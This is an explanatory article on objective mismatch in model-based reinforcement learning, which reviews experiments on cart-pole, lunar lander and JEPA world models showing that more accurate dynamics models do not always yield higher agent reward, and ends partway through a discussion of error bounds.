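# Objective mismatch: why a more accurate world model does not always make a better agent

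## What is objective mismatch?

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, building a model that predicts what its environment will do next and using the predictions to choose actions that earn reward. Objective mismatch is the gap between training the model to predict accurately and needing it to help the agent earn reward. The agent often earns no more reward, or even less, as the model's predictions improve, although designers train the model expecting reward to rise with accuracy. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, and researchers still run into it. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes a simulated lunar lander whose model kept getting better at prediction, while the reward the agent earned with it could rise and then collapse.

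### A pole on a cart

One toy problem illustrates most of the vocabulary. A hinge joins a pole to a cart, and the agent must move the cart to keep the pole from falling over. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a standard software version of the task, the *state* is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the speed at which that angle is changing. The two *actions* are a push to the left and a push to the right. The *reward* is one point for every time step. An episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

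A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. "Push towards the side the pole leans to" is a crude policy that keeps the pole up for a little while. The *return* is the total reward a policy collects, here at most 500. Usually the sum discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37. A *value function* estimates the return to expect from a state: high for an upright, nearly still pole, low for one at 11 degrees and falling. The value of taking an action $a$ in a state $s$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads, averaged over the possible next states $s'$:

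$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right]$$

The *dynamics model* supplies those next states. It is a learned function, usually a neural network, that takes a state and an action and gives a probability for each possible next state. Many researchers now call it a *world model*. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count at least six kinds of system that go by that name, including video generators. They distinguish a broad definition, in which a world model is anything that predicts future states of the world, from a narrow one, in which it predicts the consequences of actions in order to support decisions. Objective mismatch applies only to world models in the narrow sense, because a video generator that no agent uses to make decisions has only one objective.

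An agent can also learn a policy directly from experience, without a model. The main advantage of a model is that the agent needs less experience, which is slow and expensive to collect on a real robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a model-based method that could match good model-free methods on several simulated tasks. On the half-cheetah task, which involves a running robot, PETS needed 8 times less data than one of these methods and 125 times less than another.

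### Choosing actions with a model

The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reduces these methods to a loop in which the agent acts in the environment and records what happens, updates the model, updates the policy, and repeats. On the cart, the agent begins with random pushes and the pole soon falls. At every time step, it records the state, its action and the next state. A network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. The agent then uses the network to choose its pushes, the pole stays up somewhat longer, and the new records join the data for the next round of fitting.

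Methods differ in how they use the model to choose an action. Model-predictive control (MPC) makes a new plan at every time step. The planner generates many sequences of pushes and runs each through the model, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. This chain of predictions is called a *rollout*. The planner adds up the predicted reward along each rollout, carries out only the first push of the sequence with the highest total, observes where the cart and pole actually went, and plans again.

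Trying every sequence is impractical, since two possible pushes over 25 steps make more than 33 million sequences. The simplest shortcut, random shooting, tries a random sample and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method narrows the search as it goes. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) uses it in an agent called PlaNet, whose actions are continuous quantities such as forces. The planner starts with a wide bell curve, centred on zero, for each action in the sequence. It draws a batch of candidate sequences from these curves, scores each by the reward the model predicts, keeps the top few, and refits the curves to those. After several rounds, it executes the action at the centre of the first curve. When the next observation arrives, it starts again from wide curves.

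This kind of planner can be suboptimal even with a perfect model, because it evaluates action sequences fixed in advance. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which one opening move leads with equal probability to either of two states that require opposite second moves. The best fixed plan avoids that opening move and earns 20. An agent that makes the move and observes the resulting state before choosing its second move earns 30.

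Instead of planning at every step, an agent can practise inside the model beforehand. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, train the agent DreamerV3 on imagined rollouts with a horizon of 16 steps. One network, the actor, picks the actions. A second network, the critic, estimates the return beyond the end of the rollout, and training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated return. In the real environment, DreamerV3 samples actions from the actor without planning. *On Learning to Think* (2015) traces the idea to a 1990 system in which one recurrent network learned to act in trials that another simulated.

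Either way, the agent maximises the reward that the model predicts. How much reward it really gets depends on where the model is wrong.

### The two objectives

Lambert and colleagues set the two optimisation problems next to each other. Fitting the model means solving

$$\arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

and choosing actions means solving

$$\arg\max_{a_{t:t+T}} \; \mathbb{E} \sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i)$$

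In the model's objective, $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network, and the sum runs over the $N$ recorded transitions. Each term uses the probability that the model gave to the next state that occurred. Maximising this sum is maximum likelihood estimation, and the quantity is called the *one-step likelihood* because each prediction covers a single step. If the model's predictions are bell curves of fixed width, maximising it is the same as minimising the squared error of the prediction. In the controller's objective, the sum runs over the next $T$ steps of a plan, and the expectation is over the states the model predicts the plan will pass through.

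The reward $r$ appears only in the controller's objective, so the model's objective does not distinguish transitions that decide whether the pole falls from those that make no difference. Suppose two models of the cart make errors of the same size equally often, but the first errs when the pole is wobbling near upright and the second errs when the pole has tipped too far to recover. Both models have the same likelihood, but only the second is useful for balancing.

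The two objectives also have different tests. *Open-loop evaluation* compares the model's predictions with recorded data and needs no agent. *Closed-loop evaluation* lets an agent act on the predictions and scores the agent's performance. A researcher who checks only the open-loop score can miss the mismatch.

### Latent models, and what makes a model "pure"

The cart's state is four numbers, but a robot with a camera receives images. Even the small images PlaNet uses, 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, contain 12,288 numbers each. Many world models therefore compress each observation into a short internal description, the *latent state*, and predict how it will change. PlaNet learns to reconstruct images from its latent states, which gives it a rich training signal, but it plans without generating images, so it can evaluate thousands of action sequences at every step. Some newer designs drop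 the reconstruction and predict only the next latent state. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) examines objective mismatch in one family of these designs, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), where the training target is the model's own encoding of the next observation.

A *pure* world model learns only to predict, with no influence from rewards, values or goals. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which did much to popularise the term "world model", showed that such a model can still learn much of what an agent needs to drive well in a car-racing game. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving, then trained one network to compress each frame into 32 numbers and a second to predict the next 32. Only a separate controller, with 867 parameters against the world model's 4.8 million or so, had access to the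 game's score. The controller averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, enough to count as solving the game. When it could see the compressed frame but not the predictive network's memory, it averaged 632.

Other systems separate model training from the task less strictly. The loss that PETS minimises contains no reward, and Chua and colleagues recommend such models because a "reward-independent" model can serve new tasks in the same environment. But after the first trials, the data come from a planner that tries to maximise reward, so the task still affects which transitions the model learns from. PlaNet and DreamerV3 also train their models to predict reward. In DreamerV3's predecessor, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn, so their objectives cannot alter its latent states. MuZero, which plays Go, chess and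 Atari games, ties its model most closely to the task. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the model learns to predict the reward, the value and the move that a search would choose, and no term in the loss requires it to predict the next observation accurately.

### Why accuracy seemed to be enough

Reinforcement learning inherited its way of fitting models from control engineering, where building a model from measurements is called *system identification*. Gevers (2005) tells its history in *Identification for Control*. Around 1960, control theory acquired powerful model-based design methods, which worked best in fields like aerospace, where physics supplied reliable models. From 1965, engineers began to estimate models from data for systems that lacked reliable physical models. Until the late 1980s, they usually treated modeling and controller design as separate steps. They first identified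 the best model available, then designed the controller as if that model were the true system. Designing the controller this way is called the certainty equivalence principle.

For this to work, according to Lambert and colleagues, the experiments must cover the whole space of states and actions, the data must be virtually unlimited, and the resulting model must be valid everywhere, so that an engineer can use it for any task. Under those conditions it is reasonable to judge a model by its accuracy alone. The simulation lemma, which Wei and colleagues cite as the usual justification for maximum likelihood, offers some theoretical support as well. It bounds the difference between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality. The bound tightens as the model's error shrinks, provided the policy stays close to the one that collected the data.

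Model-based reinforcement learning deliberately gives up all three conditions. Its main appeal is that it needs little data. The agent collects that data while pursuing a task, so the data cluster along the paths it takes towards its goal and leave most of the space unexplored. An agent that has learned to balance a pole, for example, has seen thousands of nearly upright poles and few swinging wildly. Its model is therefore local and biased towards the task. Lambert and colleagues concede that this often causes no apparent problem, because researchers in the field seldom test whether a learned model generalises.

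### Earlier statements of the problem

Control engineers noticed this problem decades before it was called objective mismatch. Around 1990, they began to treat fitting the model and designing the controller as one combined problem, which became known as "identification for control". Gevers observes that an exact model is the best one for every purpose. When a model is only approximate, how well it suits a particular use depends on whether its errors fall where that use can tolerate them.

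His example is a system whose output, under a constant push, rises and settles at 1 (in engineers' notation, $1/(s+1)$). The model of it is a system whose output rises forever under the same push ($1/s$), so it predicts the effect of a constant push very badly. Suppose a feedback controller then pushes back against any deviation from the target with a large strength $K$. The real system under control becomes $K/(s+1+K)$, and the model under control becomes $K/(s+K)$. With $K = 100$, the real output settles at about 0.99 of its target and the model's at 1. The model is perfectly good for designing that controller, and its usefulness depends on the controller as much as on the model's error.

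*For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance* (Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne, 1996) compares two ways to collect a fixed number of measurements for building a model. An engineer can take them all with no controller running, or take some that way, design a provisional controller, and take the rest while it runs. The paper judges a model by how far the real system, run by the resulting controller, departs from its ideal behaviour. Given enough data, the second method gives the better final controller. The proof assumes that the system is linear and that its true form is among the candidate models, so that noise is the only source of error. Most robots don't meet these conditions.

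The problem is harder when none of the candidate models is right. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) pointed out that existing performance guarantees all assumed the real system was among the candidates, and gave an iterative method whose guarantees did not need that assumption. A year later, Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues wrote in *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes* that when the model class is wrong, the model that predicts best may not yield the best policy, even with unlimited data and computation.

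They tested this on a simulated cart-pole with a wind that pushed the pole downwards. Their candidate models left out the wind and could vary only the cart's mass, the pole's mass and the pole's length. With a very light wind, the maximum likelihood model still balanced the pole, scoring about 450 out of a possible 500. With a wind three times as strong, it scored only 43, while a planner that knew the true dynamics scored 413. The missing wind explains only part of this gap, because when the researchers searched the same set of models for the one with the highest estimated return, they found one that scored 385. A far more flexible model, a large table of transitions, could eventually represent the wind. But in a related test it needed about 50,000 episodes to match the planner that knew the true dynamics, whereas the search based on estimated return did well after 500.

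The same team then built a physical version in a channel of flowing water, where nobody can write down the exact dynamics. With 45 minutes of data, the model chosen by reward kept the plate upright for the full 10 seconds in all ten trials. The model chosen from the same class by maximum likelihood kept it upright for less than a second on average.

In this work, the problem arose because the models were too simple for the world they described, so a flexible enough model might avoid it. Lambert and colleagues named the problem objective mismatch in 2020 after finding it in neural networks, on the ordinary cart-pole task without wind.

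## What have experiments in simulated control found?

### Thousands of models on two tasks

Lambert and colleagues ran PETS many times on the cart-pole and the half-cheetah and kept the models it learned, 1,000 for the cart-pole and 2,400 for the half-cheetah. They then checked whether the models that predicted better also led to higher reward. They measured each model's reward as the average over ten trials with a model-predictive controller.

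A model can have a high likelihood on some transitions and a low one on others, so the researchers scored every model on three sets of data. The expert set contains only near-perfect runs. The on-policy set comes from the end of PETS runs that had solved the task. The third set covers the whole space of states and actions, using an even grid for the cart-pole and random samples for the half-cheetah, which has too many dimensions for a grid. The table gives the correlation between likelihood and reward on each set. A correlation of 1 would mean that reward rises linearly with likelihood, with no scatter, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

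| Data for scoring the models | Cart-pole transitions | Cart-pole correlation | Half-cheetah transitions | Half-cheetah correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,400 | 0.59 | 3,000 | 0.07 |
| On-policy | 3,780 | 0.34 | 90,900 | 0.46 |
| Whole space | 16,807 | −0.06 | 200,000 | 0.19 |

Likelihood is not a reliable guide to reward in these experiments. The highest of the six correlations between them is 0.59, and even there likelihood accounts for only about a third of the variation in reward. On the cart-pole, the relationship is clearest on expert data and disappears as the data spread over the whole space. Lambert and colleagues present this as the general trend, but the half-cheetah's lowest correlation is on expert data. Its models form two clusters there, which the researchers connect to a failure early in training from which the cheetah can't recover.

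The result for the cart-pole grid is the least surprising of the six, since most of the grid is situations that a balancing agent never meets. The −0.06 is a reason to distrust accuracy averaged over the whole space, but it is little evidence about accuracy where the agent goes. The expert data are a fairer test, and likelihood still leaves two thirds of the variation in the cart-pole's reward unexplained in those data.

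The correlation is weak partly because of how Lambert and colleagues calculated the likelihood. PETS normally scores a model on small batches of shuffled transitions, where one outlier can dominate a batch. When they scored unbroken stretches of a run instead, the half-cheetah's on-policy correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.63 (the main text gives 0.46 for the plot that the appendix labels 0.49). Larger shuffled batches raised it only to 0.54. On the cart-pole, switching to unbroken stretches raised the correlation only from 0.34 to 0.36.

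These models differ in several ways, including the random seed and the stage of learning, so the correlations can't isolate the effect of accuracy. In a second experiment, Lambert and colleagues trained 50 models of each of four types on one fixed dataset, the cart-pole grid. They trained each model for 500 epochs, or passes through the training data, and tested the controller after every epoch. With models that predict a probability distribution, reward rose to a peak and then declined, while validation loss, the error on transitions held out of training, was still falling slowly at epoch 500. Choosing the model with the lowest validation loss would therefore have given a worse controller than one available much earlier.

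The error on transitions from PETS's own runs, however, began to rise before the reward fell, which Lambert and colleagues took as a sign that the mismatch may be preventable on simple tasks. The error on the held-out grid data gave no such warning because those data resembled the training data, not the states the controller visits.

A reward peak before the loss minimum isn't always harmful. In an ordinary PETS run on the cart-pole, where data accumulate as the agent acts, the median reward levelled off at its maximum of 180 well before the likelihood stopped improving. The agent had already solved the task, so better predictions could not raise the reward. The same models did worse when the goal was to hold the cart away from the centre of the track, and their performance fell further as the goal moved further out. PETS had spent most of its time near the centre, so it had little data from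 elsewhere.

The third experiment tested how far a model's reward could fall without its likelihood falling too. Lambert and colleagues took a good cart-pole model, which earned a reward of 176, and altered only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They used CMA-ES, a search method that tries random variations and moves towards those that score best. Variations scored better if they lowered the reward, with a heavy penalty if the likelihood dropped. The search found a model that earned 98 over five trials and had a slightly higher likelihood than the original's 4.827. Along an expert run, the two models led to similar planned actions except for a spike at one time step.

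This is the cleanest result in the paper because the experimenters changed only the model. It proves that likelihood doesn't determine reward, even for two nearly identical networks. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models, since the experimenters deliberately searched for a bad one. Lambert and colleagues also compared ordinary models with similar likelihoods but very different rewards, and found no clear reason in the plans for the difference. Their remedy, giving more weight to transitions near the best path, requires knowing that path in advance.

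Both tasks are small, one algorithm produced all the models, and the epoch-by-epoch experiment covers only the cart-pole. Lambert and colleagues called the work an initial exploration and wanted the effect measured in other algorithms.

### One hundred checkpoints of a lunar lander

The models in those experiments predict measured quantities such as angles and speeds. *Predicting Closed-Loop Performance of Latent World Models* (Smolyanskiy, 2026) stud​ied a recurrent latent model of the kind PlaNet and DreamerV3 use. The agent plays a game in which it must set a lander down gently between two flags. It observes eight quantities, including position, speed and whether each leg touches the ground, and at each step it fires one of three engines or none. The reward grows as the lander approaches, slows down and levels out, with 100 points added for a successful landing and 100 subtracted for a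 crash. A return of 200 counts as solving the game.

Two people played 872 episodes, about 181,000 steps, including clean landings, near misses and crashes. Smolyanskiy trained the model on this fixed set for 500 epochs and saved a copy, called a checkpoint, every five epochs. The same planner then ran 20 episodes with each of the 100 checkpoints, using the cross-entropy method to look 25 steps ahead. Because the data and the planner were fixed, any difference in return between checkpoints came from the model or from chance. The model's loss includes its error in predicting the reward, so it isn't a pure world model, and some training on reward evidently doesn't rule out a mismatch.

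Returns depend heavily on chance, because some starting positions are much harder than others. The standard deviation at a single checkpoint was roughly 80 to 120 points, so an average over 20 episodes was uncertain by around 20 points. Smolyanskiy therefore smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring checkpoints. The smoothed return stayed below 100 for about the first 200 epochs, peaked at 153 near epoch 310, and dropped sharply after epoch 380, to −55 at epoch 405.

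The prediction errors did not reveal this. Validation loss was lowest at epoch 470, when the planner earned a reward of 79. The error in predicted observations 25 steps ahead was lowest at epoch 495, when it earned 56. Even the error in total predicted reward over the 25 steps, which is close to what the planner tries to maximise, was lowest at epoch 460, when it earned 3. This result is more troubling than the cart-pole result because the obvious fixes for one-step likelihood are to predict further ahead and to measure the error in predicted reward, and neither helped to choose a checkpoint here.

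In this first version, Smolyanskiy proposed a measurement that seemed to track the return. It looks at which changes in the latent state affect the predicted reward, and calculates how much of that sensitivity lies in directions that also affect the predicted observations. Out of 40 measurements, a version of this one had the strongest correlation with the smoothed return, −0.71. But neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network, and smoothing makes their returns even more alike. The 100 data points therefore amount to one rise and one fall, and among 40 measurements, one could easily turn around at the right time by chance.

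The finding did not hold up in further training runs, and Smolyanskiy's revised version, *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, withdrew the claim that the measurement predicts collapse. Within eight lunar lander runs, the measurement's correlation with return ranged from −0.55 to 0.32. The measurement also changes when the latent coordinates are rescaled, even though rescaling doesn't affect the model's predictions. The revised version then screened 27 measurements from every run, including validation loss, rollout errors and several properties of the learned dynamics. It summarized each by its average, final value, largest drop from a peak and overall trend. None of these 108 summaries predicted collapse.

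The collapse was less general than the first version suggested. With other seeds, return rose steadily through training, and runs could also differ between graphics cards. In the run that peaked at epoch 310, training had stopped at epoch 300 and resumed in a new process, which reset the optimiser's running averages and the stream of random numbers. That run alone therefore can't establish that longer training caused the collapse, though it does show that a model can become much worse for a planner while the usual errors fall. Given the later runs, a designer can't count on either a collapse or a steady rise.

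How well a checkpoint performs also depends on what uses it. Smolyanskiy trained actors inside nine of the checkpoints, as DreamerV3 does, and tested each in the real game. The best actor from the epoch-100 model averaged 223, against 210 for the best from epoch 310, although the planner did far better with the later model. The comparison is loose, since it takes the best of 20 saved actors for each model and uses one seed. However, the safest actor from the epoch-100 model averaged only 65, against 196 for epoch 310. Still, a planner and an actor evidently benefit from somewhat different qualities in a model, much as Gevers found that a model's usefulness depends on the controller.

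The problem may also occur only in certain tasks. When the same kind of model was used on a simulated arm that reaches for a target, return rose almost continuously with training and did not collapse late. The arm's reward depends almost entirely on the current observation and action. These account for only 29% of the variation in the lander's reward, so the model has to infer the rest from history and from what happens next.

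### A model that predicts its own embeddings

Prediction error is harder to interpret in a joint-embedding predictive architecture because it has no natural unit. The network learns its own latent space, so halving the distance between a predicted and an actual latent state might mean that the model predicts the world much better, or only that the space has shrunk. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, by Cheung and He, begins by solving this measurement problem.

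Their solution is a *frozen decoder*. They first train a small network $D$ to read the simulator's true state, such as a block's position and angle, from the model's encodings of real observations. Then they stop training it and apply it twice, to the encoding $z_{t+1}$ of the observation that really came next and to the model's prediction $\hat z_{t+1}$. With $s_{t+1}$ for the true next state and $d$ for the squared error, scaled by how much each quantity normally varies, this gives

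$$E_{\text{repr}} = d(D(z_{t+1}), s_{t+1}), \qquad E_{\text{pred}} = d(D(\hat z_{t+1}), s_{t+1})$$

The first error shows how well the decoder can read the state from a perfect prediction. The second is the one-step error in physical terms. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the error the predictor adds, which is zero if the prediction is perfect, however poor the decoder is. As a check, Cheung and He measured the distance between predicted and actual latent states, which involves no decoder, and found the same pattern in all their results.

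Cheung and He took released versions of LeWorldModel, which has 15 million parameters and learns from images without any reward, and trained them for five more epochs with three seeds. To plan, the agent receives an image of the goal and searches for actions that lead there. They ran each evaluation on the same 50 test cases with three planner seeds. The table shows the results on PushT, where the agent must push a block into a target position. The last column covers only test cases that begin in parts of the workspace where the training data are sparse.

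| Extra epochs | One-step error | Success, all cases (%) | Success, sparse-data cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00334 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 0.00227 | 94.4 | 89.2 |
| 2 | 0.00211 | 93.6 | 85.8 |
| 3 | 0.00207 | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| 4 | 0.00203 | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| 5 | 0.00201 | 94.7 | 87.5 |

The first epoch cut the error by 32% and raised success by 4.4 points. After that, the error kept falling in every training run, but success stayed flat. Across the fifteen checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, five for each seed, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

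An agent that succeeds 94% of the time has little room to improve, so Cheung and He looked for harder cases without using the model to define them. They divided the workspace into an 8-by-8 grid, counted how often the block's centre fell into each cell in the training data, and grouped the test cases by the block's starting cell. In the group with the sparsest data, success started at 80%, which left more room for improvement. It rose to 89% after one epoch and never reached that level again, although the model's error continued to fall.

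This rules out the ceiling as a simple explanation, but the flat stretch is weaker evidence than the correlation of −0.010 suggests. The last four epochs removed only about a quarter as much error as the first. If success had kept rising at the same rate per unit of error removed, it would have gained about 1.1 points, but Cheung and He observed a gain of 0.2. They estimate that a single evaluation can't detect differences smaller than roughly 4 to 7 points, and averaging over seeds doesn't improve on that enough to distinguish 0.2 from 1.1. In the sparse-data group, the decline after epoch 1 is two test cases out of 120. The PushT results show that one-step error is no use for ranking these checkpoints, but they don't show that further gains in accuracy had stopped helping.

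TwoRoom, where the agent has to move through a doorway from one room to another, provides a stronger test because the error changed much more. Five more epochs cut the one-step error by 93%, and success changed by −0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to 3.1. The released model succeeded in 82% to 88% of cases, so it had room to improve. On the third task, moving a cube with a simulated robot arm, the error fell by 0.3% and success rose by 1.1 points, which is well within the noise. The only change in success that clearly differs from zero is the 4.9-point gain on PushT, where the five epochs cut the error by 40%.

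Success rates also vary widely when the model is unchanged. With only the planner's seed changed, the released models scored from 84% to 96% on PushT and from 58% to 84% on the cube task. The 26-point spread on the cube task is more than five times the largest effect in the study. Cheung and He avoided some of this noise by comparing models on the same seeds, but they point out that work in this area often reports a single run, where a ten-point difference can arise by chance.

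In one study, researchers gave some models extra training with an added objective, predicting the physical state, and their one-step error on TwoRoom fell by 92%. The error of models trained for just as long without that objective fell by 93%. The gain came entirely from the additional training, but without the second group, the researchers would have credited the new objective.

The study covers one architecture, one planner and three simple tasks. It also measures the error of single-step predictions, each made from a real observation, while the planner chains many predictions together. Cheung and He don't propose a mechanism, but they think the most promising next step is to measure the error over whole rollouts.

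### Scoring every model on the same plans

In both the lunar lander and JEPA experiments, it is hard to identify causes. More training lowers the prediction error but also changes the model in other ways, so a flat or falling return can't be attributed to the error alone. A different model also leads the planner to consider different plans, carry out different actions and reach different states. A change in success might therefore come from ranking plans more accurately or from happening to search different ones.

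Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, removed the second complication. At each test state, they took a fixed set of 128 candidate plans from the end of the planner's search and ran every one in the simulator. Each model then chose from this same set, whose results the researchers already knew. They further trained LeWorldModel and a second model, DINO-WM, in three ways on several tasks, which made 18 combinations.

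Further training reduced prediction error in all 18 cases, but the quality of the chosen plans improved very unevenly. Error on the development data fell by 23% both for DINO-WM on PushT and for LeWorldModel on the cube task. For DINO-WM, the training closed 57% of the gap in plan quality between the original model's choices and choices based on the true outcomes. For LeWorldModel, it closed 8%, too little to distinguish from no improvement. Every model scored the same plans, so differences in search can't explain the contrast.

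Larger reductions in prediction error still tended to come with larger improvements in choices. Over the 18 combinations, the rank correlation between the two was 0.61. It was 0.82 for the part of the error that can change which plan looks best, but measuring that part requires actually running the candidate plans. Neither number is precise, because the 18 combinations come from only six pairings of a model and a task. Still, 0.61 is far from the near-zero correlation on PushT, which suggests that prediction error is a rough guide to the quality of choices when differences in error are large, but a poor one when they are small.

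The same experiments show that a success rate near its ceiling can hide a real improvement in the model's choices. On PushT, further training made DINO-WM choose a nearly optimal plan 31 percentage points more often. When the planner ran freely, success went from 91% to 90%, a change within the noise, although the planner ended closer to the goal on average. Some of Cheung and He's null results may hide similar improvements.

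Their TwoRoom result is harder to explain away, but it may depend on how far ahead the prediction error is measured. Lu and colleagues compared predicted and actual latent states 25 steps ahead, and found that further training alone of the same kind of model reduced the error on TwoRoom by only 10%. The two studies trained for different lengths of time and measured error differently, so the 10% and the 93% aren't strictly comparable. Still, most of the one-step improvement may not have carried over to the predictions that the planner uses.

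An experiment can also change the structure of the error while holding its size nearly constant. *Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* (2026), a study of models compressed by storing their weights at low precision, does this by adding two kinds of artificial error to one model on PushT. One is random noise with the same overall spread and correlations as the real error, and the other varies with the agent's state. Prediction error five steps ahead differed by about 1% between the two, while the success rate differed by 5.7 points. That is about 17 successes over 300 episodes, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but the two models would have looked practically equal if compared only by average prediction error.

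## Why can a model that predicts better control worse?

According to the simulation lemma, a policy earns nearly the same return in an accurate model as in the real environment. This guarantee only holds when the model is extremely accurate, so the results from simulated control do not contradict it. Below that level of accuracy, a model that predicts better can still be worse for control, for at least five reasons.

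### The simulation lemma

Wei and colleagues give the lemma in a form taken, almost unchanged, from Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*:

$$\left|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}} \;+\; \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

On the left, $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in the real environment $M$, and $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$ is its expected return in the model $\hat M$. On the right, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward possible in a single step. The model's error, $\epsilon_{\hat M}$, is how far its average log-likelihood falls below a perfect model's on the states and actions in the data, measured in nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). Maximum likelihood training lowers this error. The last term, $\epsilon_\pi$,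 is the difference between $\pi$ and the policy that collected the data, in the state where they differ most.

With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, every return lies between −100 and 100, so two returns can't differ by more than 200. If the agent keeps the policy that collected the data, the second term is zero and the first is about $14{,}000\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}}$. The bound is informative only if this is below 200, which requires a model error below about 0.0002 nats. For a model that predicts a bell curve of the right width, that means placing the centre within 2% of a standard deviation of the true centre. Guaranteeing the return to within 10 points would require an error 400 times smaller.

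Changing the policy loosens the bound further. Even with no model error on the data, the bound is informative only if the new policy differs from the old one by less than about 0.00005 nats in every state. Wei and colleagues point out that keeping the policies this close is often undesirable because the agent is usually trying to improve on the old policy quickly.

Much of this strictness comes from the long horizon. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that count, and the bound grows with its square. With a discount of 0.9 instead of 0.99, the bound becomes informative at an error of about 0.025 nats, which is 120 times larger than the error required at 0.99.

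The bound is also loose, but small model errors can still cause large errors in return. Suppose an agent earns one point per step and never falls, while its model predicts a 1% chance of a fall at every step, with no reward afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the real return is 100, but the model's estimate is $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99)$, or about 50. The model's error is only 0.01 nats, for which the lemma allows a gap of about 1,400. The actual gap of about 50 is far smaller, but it is still half the real return. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the tightest possible version of the lemma, but any correct version has to allow for cases like this one.

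Even when the bound is informative, it only limits the error in evaluating a policy and doesn't rank models. A model with a smaller prediction error has a lower limit on its evaluation error, but a model with a larger prediction error may be well below its own limit and evaluate the policy more accurately. The agent also uses the model to choose a policy, so two models may lead it to different policies. The lemma is therefore compatible with every result from the cart-pole, the lunar lander and PushT.

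### Capacity spent on irrelevant detail

A model with too few parameters can't fit everything. Likelihood training then favours whatever makes up most of the data, whether or not it affects the reward.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang et al., 2026) studies software agents that write many candidate programs and have to choose between them, ideally without running them all. A program's log typically has a few entries about its score and many more about its progress. The paper simplifies this to a minimal example in which each of two actions produces a string of bits. One bit is the reward and the rest are irrelevant. The model has only one adjustable number per action, which is the chance that each bit in the string is a 1.

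With $q$ for the true chance of reward, $m$ for the true rate of the irrelevant bits and $d$ for how many of them there are, the likelihood is highest at the average rate over the whole string:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{q + d\,m}{1 + d}$$

The table gives an example with nine irrelevant bits.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of reward | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| True rate of each irrelevant bit | 0.2 | 0.6 |
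| Fitted rate, used to predict the reward | 0.255 | 0.565 |

The agent picks action 2, which is rewarded a third as often. A model with rates of 0.75 and 0.25 would lead it to the right choice, but that model predicts the strings much worse. Its average log-likelihood is −11.1 nats for action 1 and −9.1 for action 2, compared with −5.7 and −6.8 for the fitted model. More data would only confirm the fitted rates. With one irrelevant bit, an agent using the fitted model still chooses correctly, but with two it already chooses wrongly.

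A second parameter would solve the problem by letting the model fit the reward bit separately. Real networks have millions of parameters and no such restriction, so the example shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common. Predicting images comes closest to the same situation. A ball that covers 20 pixels accounts for 60 of the 12,288 numbers in one of PlaNet's images, about half a percent. A model that loses track of the ball may have a lower average error than one that follows the ball but blurs the background.

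### Accuracy in the wrong places

Validation error is an average over recorded data, but the agent may use the model in quite different situations. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell, puts this difference into a formula. It counts costs instead of rewards, so a lower $J$ is better:

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{oc}} + \frac{c^{\hat\pi} + c^{\pi'}}{2}\,H\,\epsilon_{\text{prd}}$$

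Here $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the agent derives from the model, and $\pi'$ is any policy we compare it with. $\epsilon_{\text{oc}}$ is the planner's own shortfall, $\epsilon_{\text{prd}}$ is the average prediction error on the training data, and $H$ is a factor that grows with the horizon. The new quantity, $c$, is defined for each policy as the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often that pair occurs in the data.

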